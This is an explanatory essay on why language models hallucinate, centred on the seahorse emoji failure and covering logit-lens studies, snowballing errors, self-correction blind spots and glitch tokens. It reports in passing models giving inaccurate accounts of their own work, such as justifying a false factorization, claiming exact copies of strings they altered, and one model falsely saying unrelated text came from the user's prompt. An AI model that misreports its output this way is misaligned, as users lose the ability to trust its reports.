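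This safeguard would probably catch some invented details. In the 2025 paper, a DeepSeek model gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday in three attempts, although its instructions were to answer only if it knew the date. The safeguard would not catch a false "yes" that the model repeats every time.

### Is the incentive to guess the whole explanation?

In a talk that shares the title of the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Vempala describes the work as "entirely theoretical". The paper's survey of benchmarks shows how tests award points, but not that this grading caused models to guess. Kalai and colleagues reply in the *Nature* version that developers use scores to choose data, algorithms and finished models, so the scores shape behaviour even if nobody trains on a benchmark directly. This is plausible, but their experiment does not test it, because it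 compares scores for existing models and does not train new ones under different rules.

Public benchmarks are probably not the only cause. When asked about invented concepts, Gemma 3 12B hallucinated about ten times as often as Llama 3.1 8B, though the developers of both models faced much the same benchmarks. Each company's training choices probably account for much of this gap.

OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination is avoidable, even if the theory seems to imply otherwise, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. The 2025 paper gives the extreme example of a program that has a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use as a general assistant, so the practical problem is choosing which questions to decline.

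Telling a model not to hallucinate does not solve this. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 general-knowledge questions without giving it any sources. An instruction not to generate hallucinations cut wrong answers from 28.7% to 19.1% of replies, but it also cut correct answers from 25.1% to 15.5%. The model declined more often but did not get better at choosing when to decline, since 46.7% of its attempted answers were correct without the instruction and 44.8% with it.

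The *Nature* experiment showed a similar weakness. All four models declined more often when the stated penalty rose, but without the safeguard they scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Clear rules help only if a model has a usable signal of which of its answers are likely to be correct.

### How a model might register that it knows a name

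In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that break a hidden state into a few directions from a large learned list. Many of these directions match something a person can recognise, such as a topic or tone.

The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if a model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out the rest. They scored each direction by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. Some directions were activated almost only by known names and others almost only by unknown ones, across all four categories. The clearest were in the middle layers. One direction for unknown names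 was activated by the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and by the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these directions affect what a model writes, the researchers changed the hidden state *h* while the model was running:

*h*_new = *h* + α*d*

Here *d* is the direction and α sets the strength of the change. The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the direction for unknown names made the model decline almost every time, and could also make it decline questions about a famous player. Adding the direction for known names reduced refusals slightly. In one example, it made the model invent an answer about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, after the unmodified model had correctly declined. Removing the direction for unknown names from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker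 in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

One possible explanation is that an assistant declines by default when a question asks for facts it may lack, and that recognising a name switches this refusal off. If the name seems familiar but the model has not learned the requested fact, nothing would stop it from producing a plausible detail. The evidence from Ferrando and colleagues supports this only in part. Their strongest result is that a signal for unfamiliar names causes refusals, while the signal for familiar names reduced them only slightly.

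They also found how the signal interferes with recall. In Gemma 2 2B, certain parts of the later layers normally attend to the name and copy facts from it to the position where the answer begins. The direction for unknown names reduced that attention, even when the name was a known one.

A separate search found a direction in the hidden states of another small Gemma chat model that partly predicts wrong answers. Given one correct and one wrong answer chosen at random, it would rank them in the right order about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers tested it only on questions the model had answered, so the hidden states held some information about likely errors that did not lead the model to decline.

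The main experiments did not include emoji. "Seahorse" and "emoji" are both familiar words, but the response to "Turquoise Submarine" shows that familiar words alone do not make a name register as known. Researchers could compare how strongly each direction responds to "seahorse emoji", "dolphin emoji" and an unlikely request such as "tax form emoji". If false recognition causes the error, the responses to "seahorse emoji" should be closer to those for "dolphin emoji" than to those for "tax form emoji", and adding the direction for unknown names should move the model's answer from "yes" towards "no".

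If the seahorse emoji registers as unknown and the model still answers "yes", the cause must lie in how the model turns that signal into an answer. Ferrando and colleagues found something similar when they asked models whether they were sure they knew a name. The models leaned towards "yes" even for unfamiliar names, and adding the directions changed this only slightly.

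## Why does it print a different emoji and then try again?

Before a model prints the wrong animal, it has usually written something like "Yes, there is a seahorse emoji:". In ordinary text, an emoji almost always follows a sentence like that. The model therefore gives most of its probability to emoji, none of which is correct, and little to words such as "unfortunately" that would let it change course.

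### How the output layer arrives at a horse

The blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces an explanation by Brian Huang, who says the model's layers build a hidden state that amounts to "seahorse" plus "emoji". He compares this to word2vec, an older method that represents words as lists of numbers, which can be added and subtracted to combine meanings. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen". A hidden state for "horse" plus "emoji" would match the output layer's row for the horse emoji. No row matches "seahorse" plus "emoji", so the highest score goes to something related, which in Huang's example is a fish.

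A toy model with three numbers per hidden state shows the arithmetic. The first number stands for "horse", the second for "sea" and the third for "emoji". A hidden state that combines all three is (1, 1, 1). The vocabulary has a horse emoji with the row (1, 0, 1), a fish emoji with (0, 1, 1), and the word "seahorse" with (1, 1, −1), where the −1 marks it as a word and not an emoji. The logits are the dot products of these rows with the hidden state. The last column shows what would happen if the vocabulary also had a seahorse emoji.

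| Token | Row | Logit | Probability | Probability with a seahorse emoji added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 42% | 20% |
| Fish emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 42% | 20% |
| Word "seahorse" | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 16% | 7% |
| Seahorse emoji | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | – | 53% |

The hidden state is the same in both cases. With a fourth row, it would produce the right character 53% of the time. Without that row, the softmax divides the 53% among the other three tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, so the model prints a horse or a fish 84% of the time.

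A larger hidden state would not help. If all three of its numbers were tripled, the logits would be 6, 6 and 3, and the horse and the fish would each get about 49%. The model would then almost certainly output an emoji, but the two animals would still be equally likely.

The softmax hides a poor match because adding the same number *c* to every logit multiplies every term by exp(*c*), which cancels out:

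exp(*z*ᵢ + *c*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ + *c*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Logits of 2, 2 and 1 therefore give the same probabilities as −8, −8 and −9. An even split like the one between the horse and the fish also appears when two tokens are both good choices, such as "big" and "large", so it doesn't reliably indicate a problem.

Huang's phrase "the closest token" is a simplification, because a dot product also depends on how large the numbers in a token's row are. For this reason, some tokens can never get the top score, whatever the hidden state, but the seahorse problem is different.

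### Is a missing token to blame?

Models have no token for a seahorse emoji, but this cannot be the whole cause of the failure, because they can print other emoji that have no token of their own. People often give the missing token as the cause, and *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) presents the failure as a vocabulary gap.

Computers usually store text in UTF-8, a scheme that turns each code point into one to four bytes. The animal emoji take four. Written as 21 binary digits, the code point of the fish, U+1F41F, is

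000 011111 010000 011111

UTF-8 puts 11110 in front of the first group and 10 in front of each of the others. This gives four bytes of eight digits each, which in base sixteen are F0 9F 90 9F. The same procedure gives the bytes of some other emoji that models have printed in place of a seahorse:

| Emoji | Code point | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical fish | U+1F420 | F0 9F 90 A0 |
| Horse face | U+1F434 | F0 9F 90 B4 |
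| Octopus | U+1F419 | F0 9F 90 99 |
| Unicorn | U+1F984 | F0 9F A6 84 |
| Seal | U+1F9AD | F0 9F A6 AD |

Many tokenizers use byte-level encoding, which starts with a token for each of the 256 possible bytes and adds longer tokens for byte sequences that occur often. A model with such a vocabulary can produce even a character that Unicode assigned after developers fixed the vocabulary. For example, the cracking face emoji, planned as U+1FAEB, has the bytes F0 9F AB AB. A model from 2024 could print it if a user supplied the code point and the model converted it to those bytes correctly.

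If a model spells an emoji byte by byte, it chooses the animal in stages. The fish, the tropical fish and the horse face all start with the bytes F0 9F 90, so the model chooses between them only at the fourth and last byte. The first three bytes narrow the options to 64 characters, nearly all of them animals. The unicorn and the seal are already ruled out, because their third byte is A6.

The probability of each emoji is the product of the probabilities at each stage. Suppose that after F0 9F, a model gives the byte 90 a probability of 60% and A6 a probability of 30%. If it gives the last byte of the horse face a probability of 45% after 90, it will print a horse face 27% of the time. If it gives the last byte of the unicorn a probability of 50% after A6, it will print a unicorn 15% of the time. A model with a single token for each common emoji chooses in one step, as in the toy example.

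In both cases, the model can't spell a seahorse emoji because it hasn't learned a link from "seahorse" to any sequence of bytes, not because its vocabulary prevents it. It can learn such a link for the dolphin because the word and the emoji often appear together in training text, but there is no seahorse emoji, so there are no bytes to learn.

The links that models do learn can be strange. Erziev (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o interpreted a meaningless string of Byzantine musical symbols as "say abracadabra". Erziev suggests that such readings come partly from accidental correlations created by byte-pair encoding, the usual method of merging bytes into tokens. Something similar might explain why Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5 7B printed a sauropod, a long-necked dinosaur, in a reply on SeahorseBench. The sauropod's bytes, F0 9F A6 95, differ from the squid's only in the last byte. But this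 is one reply, and nobody has looked inside the model to find the cause.

### What the middle layers show

Nobody can check Huang's claim about hidden states from the printed text alone. Theia Vogel looked for evidence with the logit lens, which *interpreting GPT* introduced in 2020. The method applies the output layer to the hidden state after every layer, as if the model had stopped there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This roughly shows how the model's guess at the next token changes from layer to layer.

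Vogel applied the lens to Llama 3.3 70B at the point where the seahorse emoji should come. In the middle layers, the readings combined "seahorse" with "emoji", as Huang's account predicts. This combination only became an existing character at the end. Vogel concluded that the model was building a representation of a seahorse emoji, which the output layer turned into the nearest available match.

An earlier study, *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), found a similar order of events in translation. It used the logit lens on Llama 2, an older model from the same family, while the model translated the French word "fleur" into Chinese. The lens showed no suitable tokens in the first half of the layers. Then the English word "flower" suddenly appeared, and the Chinese character replaced it in the last layers. The model seemed to represent the meaning first and convert it into the required form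 later. With the seahorse, there is no correct emoji to convert the meaning into.

The logit lens applies the output layer to hidden states in the middle of a model, but those states serve as input to the next layer, and training never requires the output layer to read them. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, warns that the readings can therefore be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers. It uses readings from only the last ten layers and does not treat them as direct evidence of causation. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call the logit lens "often brittle". They trained a small correction to apply to each layer before decoding, and found the corrected readings more reliable on models of up to 20 billion parameters.

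Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is. Anthropic's newer J-Lens aims to correct for the mismatch between early layers and the output layer. An independent test on two small models, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, found that the old lens did better at all 11 layers of one and 22 of 23 layers of the other. These models are far smaller and older than Llama 3.3 70B, so the test is weak evidence about whether Vogel's readings are accurate.

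Even if the lens is accurate, its output could have another explanation. The lens can only show tokens, and there is no token for a seahorse emoji. It can show tokens related to seahorses and tokens related to emoji, but a person has to decide that together they represent a single thing. Both kinds of token could score highly just because the preceding text contains the words "seahorse emoji" and makes an emoji likely to come next, without the model having combined them. A useful control would be a sentence that mentions the seahorse emoji but correctly calls for a different one, such as "There is no seahorse emoji, so here is a crab:". If both kinds of token also score highly there, the pattern is not specific to the failure.

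Vogel also studied only one model and did not test the effect of changing its hidden state. In the toy example, removing "sea" changes the state from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 1). The probability of the horse emoji then rises from 42% to 67%, and that of the fish falls from 42% to 24%. Researchers could try the same in Llama by finding the direction for "sea" and subtracting it. If the model then printed horses more often and fish less often, that would be evidence that the combination causes the wrong emoji.

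The wrong emoji that several models print provide some support for Huang's account. Most of those on SeahorseBench are horses, unicorns or sea animals, which is what a mixture of "horse", "sea" and "emoji" should produce. The sauropod does not fit, though it came from one of the smallest models tested.

### Why the model tries again

Once the model has printed a horse emoji, the emoji becomes part of its input, and the model can process it like any emoji in a user's message. The horse emoji appeared in many training texts about horses, so words such as "Wait, no, that's a horse" become likely. Before printing the emoji, the model had no character to compare with the word "seahorse".

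The model has now written that the emoji it printed is a horse, but its earlier claim that a seahorse emoji exists is still in the text. A natural way to continue without contradicting either statement is "The actual seahorse emoji is:". The model is then back at the point where it first failed, with a similar hidden state and the same vocabulary.

Training text contains few examples of a writer trying to produce an emoji, getting a different one and concluding that the first does not exist, because people who choose the wrong emoji usually delete it before sending the message. Post-training could teach a model to draw that conclusion, because developers can score the model's own replies, but only if they happen to include requests for emoji that don't exist.

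Long before the seahorse episode, researchers studied how an early mistake affects the rest of an answer. Zhang, Press and colleagues (*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, 2023) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working through several steps. A third asked whether a number is prime, a third whether there had been a US senator with a certain background, and a third whether a series of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 began 95.67% of its answers with "yes" or "no", and ChatGPT 98.40%. On average, GPT-4 was right only 16.6% of the time and ChatGPT 39.87%.

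After giving a wrong answer, the models always justified it. GPT-4 claimed that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. Zhang and colleagues then showed each false claim from these justifications to the same model in a new conversation. GPT-4 recognised 87.03% of them as false and ChatGPT 67.37%. The models had enough information to reject most of these claims, but still made them when justifying an answer they had already given.

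Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed many of the errors, including all of those about senators. In the remaining wrong answers, the models could still recognise most of the false claims as incorrect. Choosing tokens more randomly did not help.

More recent work suggests that the effect persists and may grow with model size. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compared how often a claim in a long answer was unsupported when the claim just before it was unsupported and when that claim was supported. The ratio of the first rate to the second rose from 1.28 to 2.85 as the models got larger. At a ratio of 2.85, if 10% of claims after a supported claim were unsupported, 28.5% of claims after an unsupported claim would be.

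Part of this may be because a model knows some topics badly, so all its claims about them are more likely to be wrong. Among the study's answers that contained both kinds of claim, the ratio was smaller but still rose, from 1.08 to 1.71.

GPT-4 defended its false factorization, whereas the seahorse models often reject the emoji they have just printed. They keep defending the claim that a seahorse emoji exists.

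### Why the correction stops at the emoji

A model may correct an error in a user's message but leave the same error alone in its own reply. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing identical errors in each place. In one example, a user asks for the sum of 1 and 1. If the model's own reply already contains "The answer is 3", the model ends its reply there. If the same sentence appears in the user's message, the model explains that the answer is 2.

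Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases where the model still reaches the right answer. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in user messages but 28.4% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 64.5%. The average blind spot was also 64.5% across 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning before answering. The errors ranged from trivial sums to mistakes in longer mathematical solutions. Two closed models from Anthropic had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

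Tsui inserted these errors artificially. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Zhang and colleagues reported much higher rates, 67% and 87%, but they extracted one short claim at a time and asked directly about it, which makes an error much easier to spot. Some of the errors in Tsui's test may also have been beyond the model's knowledge.

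The simplest remedy, adding the word "Wait" after the error, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training. Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training examples. In several common collections of sample conversations, the typical answer contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%, which supports this explanation.

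Models often write "Wait" and "Actually" in their seahorse replies, and they do correct the emoji. These words usually come right after a wrong character, so the character is the most obvious thing to correct. The opening "yes" is further back and may stay uncorrected while the model changes the emoji several times. Researchers could test whether Tsui's blind spot applies here by putting the sentence "There is a seahorse emoji" in the user's message in half of the trials and at the start of the model's reply in the other half. If it does, models should reject the sentence more often when it comes from the user. A model that believes the emoji exists might accept the sentence in both cases.

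### How the retries end

The transcripts on SeahorseBench end in several ways. Qwen2.5 7B printed a dinosaur emoji, did not try to correct it, and added that the character belongs to the "fish family" of emoji. In two replies, Kimi K2 retracted its claim after three or four wrong characters.

Qwen3 Max took longer. In one reply on SeahorseBench, it printed and rejected a horse, a seal, another horse, a tropical fish and an otter. It then wrote that it was joking, announced the official emoji again and printed another horse. After listing several of these animals again, it said that Unicode has no seahorse emoji. But it also suggested that an existing proposal might still succeed, although Unicode had rejected the 2018 proposal years before.

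Another reply by Kimi K2 contained no retraction. The model printed the horse face more than fifteen times, labelled most of these attempts as wrong, and gave each new one a heading such as "Final answer", "Correction" or "Final truth". At one point it described the reply as repetitive, but it continued until the recorded text broke off mid-sentence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much the same with the dolphin.

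These examples show what can happen, but not how often it happens. For each early release, only 60 of the 360 calls collected replies, and the rest graded them. The website displays three randomly chosen replies per release.

A simple calculation shows how the same process can lead to either a retraction or an endless loop. Suppose that after each wrong emoji a model has a 25% chance of admitting that none exists, and otherwise tries again. About 58% of replies will then end within three attempts, and only about 6% will go beyond ten. Now suppose instead that every failed attempt halves the chance of an admission, from 25% to 12.5%, then 6.25% and so on. The chance that a reply never admits the mistake is

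(1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.125) × (1 − 0.0625) × … ≈ 0.58

More than half of the replies would then continue until they reached the length limit.

As wrong emoji accumulate, a model could become more or less likely to admit that the right one is missing. Each wrong emoji is further evidence that it is missing, and a text with many failed attempts is more likely to end in a retraction. But repetition also makes more repetition likely. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) argues that repeating a wrong answer strengthens a model's association with that answer. After ten horse emoji, the most predictable next character is another horse, even if the model has called each one wrong.

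Models can also get stuck in loops like this when everything they are asked for exists. *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports loops in Google's Gemma 4 models when they were asked for long lists, such as the 88 constellations or the 151 original Pokémon. Some replies repeated the same text word for word, while in others the entries gradually turned into a single answer. The loops occurred at rates of up to 95% and persisted despite changes to the wording and to most settings for choosing tokens. The missing seahorse emoji explains why the first attempt fails, but a general tendency to repeat could explain why a reply like Kimi K2's never stops.

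### Is this a hallucination or a correct thought with no outlet?

Spicker argues that the failure differs from an ordinary hallucination because "the model knows what it wants to output but cannot output it". On this view, an ordinary hallucination comes from wrong information about the world, while the seahorse error reveals a gap in what a model knows about its own vocabulary. Spicker considers failures like the seahorse error underappreciated.

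Huang and Vogel's explanation fits the wrong character fairly well. If it is correct, the hidden state already contains the right combination, and the error appears only when the output layer turns it into a character. The model also rejects the horse quickly, which suggests that it has not confused the two animals.

It does not explain the false "yes", because the models in Vogel's one-word test answered "yes" every time without having to print an emoji. The "yes" is an ordinary hallucination about a fact of the world. A model can correctly answer whether Unicode contains a seahorse emoji without any information about its own vocabulary.

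Calling the internal state a correct thought also claims too much. A person can imagine a purple elephant without believing that one exists. Similarly, a model can combine "seahorse" and "emoji" without any information about whether Unicode contains a seahorse emoji. The model would need this combination to print the emoji if there were one, but the combination is neither true nor false until the reply adds that such an emoji exists.

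A defender of Spicker's view could reply that the two errors have the same source. Perhaps a model says "yes" because it can easily represent a seahorse emoji but cannot check whether the output layer can turn that representation into a character. But a model should be able to combine "tax form" and "emoji" just as easily, so if ease of combination were enough, models would say that almost any imaginable emoji exists. Jung and Gonen tested invented concepts rather than emoji, but several models rejected most of them when asked directly whether they exist, which suggests that ease of combination is not enough. The model would also need some reason to consider a seahorse emoji plausible, such as the many other sea animals in Unicode, so the explanation would still depend on a false belief about the world.

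The model announces a seahorse emoji and keeps trying to print it because of its false belief that one exists. Each attempt fails because "seahorse" isn't linked to any character.

A simple experiment could separate the two. In half of the trials, a user could tell the model that the code "[SH]" displays a seahorse emoji in this conversation, then ask whether Unicode has one and request it. This would give the model the missing link without correcting its belief that the emoji exists. If the lack of a link causes the wrong characters, the model should answer "yes", print "[SH]" and stop. If it still printed a horse and tried again, that would be evidence against Huang's explanation. In the other half, the user should instead tell the model, truthfully, that Unicode has no seahorse emoji. That should remove the "yes" and most of the attempts to print one.

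## Which other strings can a model discuss but not produce?

A model can usually print an emoji that has no token of its own by spelling out its bytes. Quarel found in *I blame the tokenizer* that one of the three globe emoji has its own token in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2, while the laughing face with tears does not.

An emoji can also have a token that the model never uses. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) examined Command R, a model from Cohere, where both of them worked. Its vocabulary includes more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that the tokenizer never uses when it splits text. These tokens therefore never appeared in training, where the same emoji presumably appeared as sequences of other tokens.

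Land and Bartolo did find one real gap, in StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code. Its tokenizer has no token for the byte F1, so the models cannot produce any character whose UTF-8 encoding starts with that byte. This does no harm at present, because only the encodings of code points U+40000 to U+7FFFF do, and Unicode has not assigned any of them.

Most strings that a model cannot produce do have tokens. The cause of the failure varies, and so does the model's description of it to the user.

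### How a token ends up with too little training

Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from a smaller, different collection of text. With byte-pair encoding, a program repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text can get its own token even if it hardly appears in the model's training text. Such a token is under-trained, and people often call it a glitch token.

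One example is " davidjl", with a space at the start, which has its own token in GPT-4's vocabulary. Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, suggests that it comes from the name of a Reddit user who had posted 163,477 times in a forum devoted to counting. A single document can be enough to add a token to a vocabulary. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2 to one file that demonstrates how long a variable name in the programming language Java can be, and others to a word-game program with a list of Swiss German words.

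Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has tokens for both " TheNitromeFan" and " TheNitrome". The tokenizer uses the longer token whenever the full name occurs in a text, so it almost never uses the shorter one.

A model tends to have more severely under-trained tokens when its tokenizer was built from different text than the model was trained on. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 such tokens in GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer was built from the model's own training text. They confirmed 178 in OLMo v1.7 7B, which reuses that tokenizer but was trained on different text, and 200 in GPT-J 6B, which reuses GPT-2's tokenizer. The models differ in other ways too, but a tokenizer taken from another model was one of the clearest warning signs of under-trained tokens across all the models tested.

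### Why the model neither reads nor writes it properly

A model almost never outputs such a token, because training lowers the logit of every token that does not come next, in proportion to its probability *p*ᵢ. With *h* as the hidden state and η as the size of a training step, each step of basic training changes the token's row in the output layer as follows:

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ − η *p*ᵢ *h*

The row moves slightly in the direction opposite to the current hidden state. Suppose a model's hidden states are mostly close to (3, 1). A row that starts at (0, 0) will drift towards something like (−0.6, −0.2), which gives a logit of −2 for a typical hidden state. The rows of all unused tokens receive nearly the same pushes, so they end up pointing the same way.

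Reading a token depends on the numbers that represent it when it enters the model. Many models keep these numbers in a separate table from the output layer's, and training adjusts a token's row only when the token appears in the text. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step. If it shrinks an unused row by 0.001% each time, only about 0.7% of the row's original size remains after 500,000 steps. When the model reads that token, its layers start from numbers that training never connected to a meaning. Some models, including GPT-2, use one table for both reading and producing tokens, so the pushes in the output layer also change how the model reads the token.

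A reader's comment on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, a LessWrong forum post, adds that a model learns to copy from its input only the tokens it needed to copy during training. A request to repeat an under-trained token can therefore fail at several points at once.

### What models print instead

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found the problem while sorting the tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* explains that they noticed the tokens nearest the centre of the 50,257 that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share because these kept turning up in the results. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp". In their first post, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported that such strings made both models behave very strangely. The replies included insults, and GPT-3 could give different answers to the same prompt even with a setting that should always pick the most likely token.

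A model's wrong output was often the same each time. According to posts archived as *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), ChatGPT very reliably answered "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", while an older OpenAI model answered "disperse". One user had used such differences to work out which models were related. GPT-4 turned " davidjl" into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

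*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes a search through the 128,000 tokens of two newer models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models were instructed to repeat a string and write nothing else. They treated the token " Nameeee" as an emoji in some cases and as a mathematical expression in others.

Land and Bartolo asked several commercial models to put a list of "passwords" on separate lines without changing any of them, and included under-trained tokens in the list. OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o got many of them wrong. Some replies became repetitive. In others, the model printed a different string and could not tell it apart from the one in the request. In one of the paper's examples, the model warned the user that the second and third passwords were identical to the first, although they were different strings.

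Under-trained tokens differ from the seahorse emoji because they disrupt the model's reading of the request as well as its writing of the answer. When a model prints a horse emoji instead of a seahorse, it can go on to write that it printed a horse, because the horse is an ordinary character that it reads correctly. But if the model has misread an under-trained token in the request, comparing the original with the copy will not reveal the error, and the model may naturally go on to claim that it copied everything exactly.

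### How to find such tokens

Li and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, collected 7,895 glitch tokens and built a detector that searches for clusters among the numbers that represent tokens. Land and Bartolo's method uses the effects of training more directly. For models with two separate tables, it looks for tokens with very small input rows. For models with one shared table, it starts with tokens that are certainly unused, such as reserved placeholders, and averages their rows into a reference *u*. It then computes the cosine distance of every other row from *u*:

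*C*ᵢ = 1 − (*w*ᵢ · *u*) / (‖*w*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*‖)

The distance is 0 for a row that points the same way as *u* and 1 for a row at a right angle to it. A small distance means that the token's row probably received the same training updates as the rows of unused tokens.

The method then tests the most suspicious 2% of tokens on three prompts that would make an ordinary token almost certain to come next, for example by repeating it many times. It confirms a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% on all three. Usually between 5% and 50% of the candidates met this condition, or about 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens and Llama 3 8B had 556. " SolidGoldMagikarp" met the condition in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, so a token that is strange in one model can be less harmful, or even harmless, in another with the same vocabulary.

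Land and Bartolo could check the method on OLMo because its training text is public. The size of a token's input row closely matched how often the token had appeared in training. They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 suitable tokens, and 191 met the condition. The suspicious 2% included 175 of these, or about 92%.

Miyashita proposed a faster search in 2026 that needs only the output layer's weights and never runs the model. It uses the same matrix decomposition that revealed clusters of related tokens. The decomposition describes the output layer as a set of directions, each with a strength *S*ₖ. Let *U*ᵥₖ be the share of token *v* in direction *k*. The token's score is

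WPS(*v*) = Σₖ *S*ₖ |*U*ᵥₖ|

A token with a low score contributes little to any of the strong directions. Miyashita flagged every token whose score was more than two standard deviations below the average. This gave 9,819 candidates in GPT-OSS-120B (4.88% of its vocabulary), 5,543 in Gemma-2-2B (2.17%) and 5,885 in Qwen2.5-1.5B (3.87%).

About 2.3% of the values in any bell-shaped distribution fall below such a cutoff, so these percentages do not show how many tokens are faulty. Miyashita did not measure how many candidates cause errors or how many faulty tokens the search misses. The lists contain plausible cases, such as Chinese lottery advertisements in GPT-OSS-120B and a token that users in East Asia had already reported. But many of the lowest scores in GPT-OSS-120B belong to empty reserved entries, and most of those in Gemma-2-2B belong to single characters and control characters.

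### A token can fail when its string does not

Other tests give much higher numbers. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked ten open models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every entry in their vocabularies. On average, the models failed at least one task on 14.88% of entries, which the paper counted as glitches. Individual models failed to repeat between about 7% and 10% of entries. These results do not show that the problem has grown since 2024, because a single wrong copy counted as a failure, whereas Land and Bartolo required a probability below 1% on all three prompts.

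Tang and colleagues also tested a repair that shows where the fault lies. Many strings can be split into tokens in more than one way. In Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the model can also receive the same letters as several shorter tokens. Without changing the model, the repair searches in advance for a split of each string that works well, then substitutes those tokens whenever the glitch token appears in the input.

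This fixed 85.1% of the glitch tokens on average. The choice of pieces mattered, since splitting each token into the two parts the tokenizer had merged to form it fixed only 38% to 44% in the three models tested. About 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B had no usable alternative, mostly because they were already single bytes or other basic units.

The models could therefore handle most of these strings once they received them in familiar pieces. The final tests used the same kinds of task as the search, but with different wording, so the average may be somewhat too high. On a separate copying task, accuracy on inputs with glitch tokens rose from 39.5% to 65.7% across five models. About a third of the copies were still wrong, which suggests the token is not always the only problem.

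Splitting the input can't help with a seahorse emoji, because there is no character for the model to copy.

Tang and colleagues cite reports that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The report on Claude, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), describes a trigger made of common words and punctuation instead of a glitch token. The trigger is the phrase "see the below" followed by a dash on a new line. The model responds with unrelated text, as if it were completing a document that the user had left unfinished. When asked why it wrote this, it consistently answers that the text was in the user's prompt, which is false, even though it can read every token.

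### Tokens that can never rank first

Even with unlimited training text, the arrangement of rows in an output layer can make it impossible for some tokens to get the top score. The simplest case has one number *h* in each hidden state and three tokens, with rows −1, 0 and +1. Their logits are

−*h*, 0, *h*

The third token scores highest when *h* is positive, and the first scores highest when *h* is negative. All three tie at *h* = 0, so the middle token never scores highest on its own, whatever the earlier layers compute.

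The middle token's probability is 1/(1 + exp(*h*) + exp(−*h*)), which is at most one third. If the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the middle token can still appear, about 24% of the time when *h* is 1. It disappears only if the software always picks the most probable token.

The same thing can happen with longer hidden states. Suppose that the row of token *t* is a weighted average of other rows, with weights *a*ᵢ that are not negative and add up to one. Then

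*w*ₜ · *h* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ · *h*) ≤ maxᵢ (*w*ᵢ · *h*)

A token whose score is always a weighted average of other tokens' scores can never score higher than all of them. With two numbers per hidden state, this applies to a token whose row lies inside a triangle formed by three other tokens' rows.

Some output layers also add a fixed number, called a bias, to each logit. If the middle token in the example has a bias of 1, its logit is 1 instead of 0, which is the highest of the three whenever *h* is between −1 and 1. A bias can therefore make it possible to produce a token, but only if the model produces hidden states in the right range.

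Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 7 language models and 143 translation models for tokens that can never receive the highest score. For each token, a program first looked for a hidden state that would give it the highest score, starting from the token's own row in the output matrix. If another token scored higher, the program reflected the state across the boundary between the two and tried again. When this failed, a slower linear programming method either found a state that worked or proved that none existed within realistic limits.

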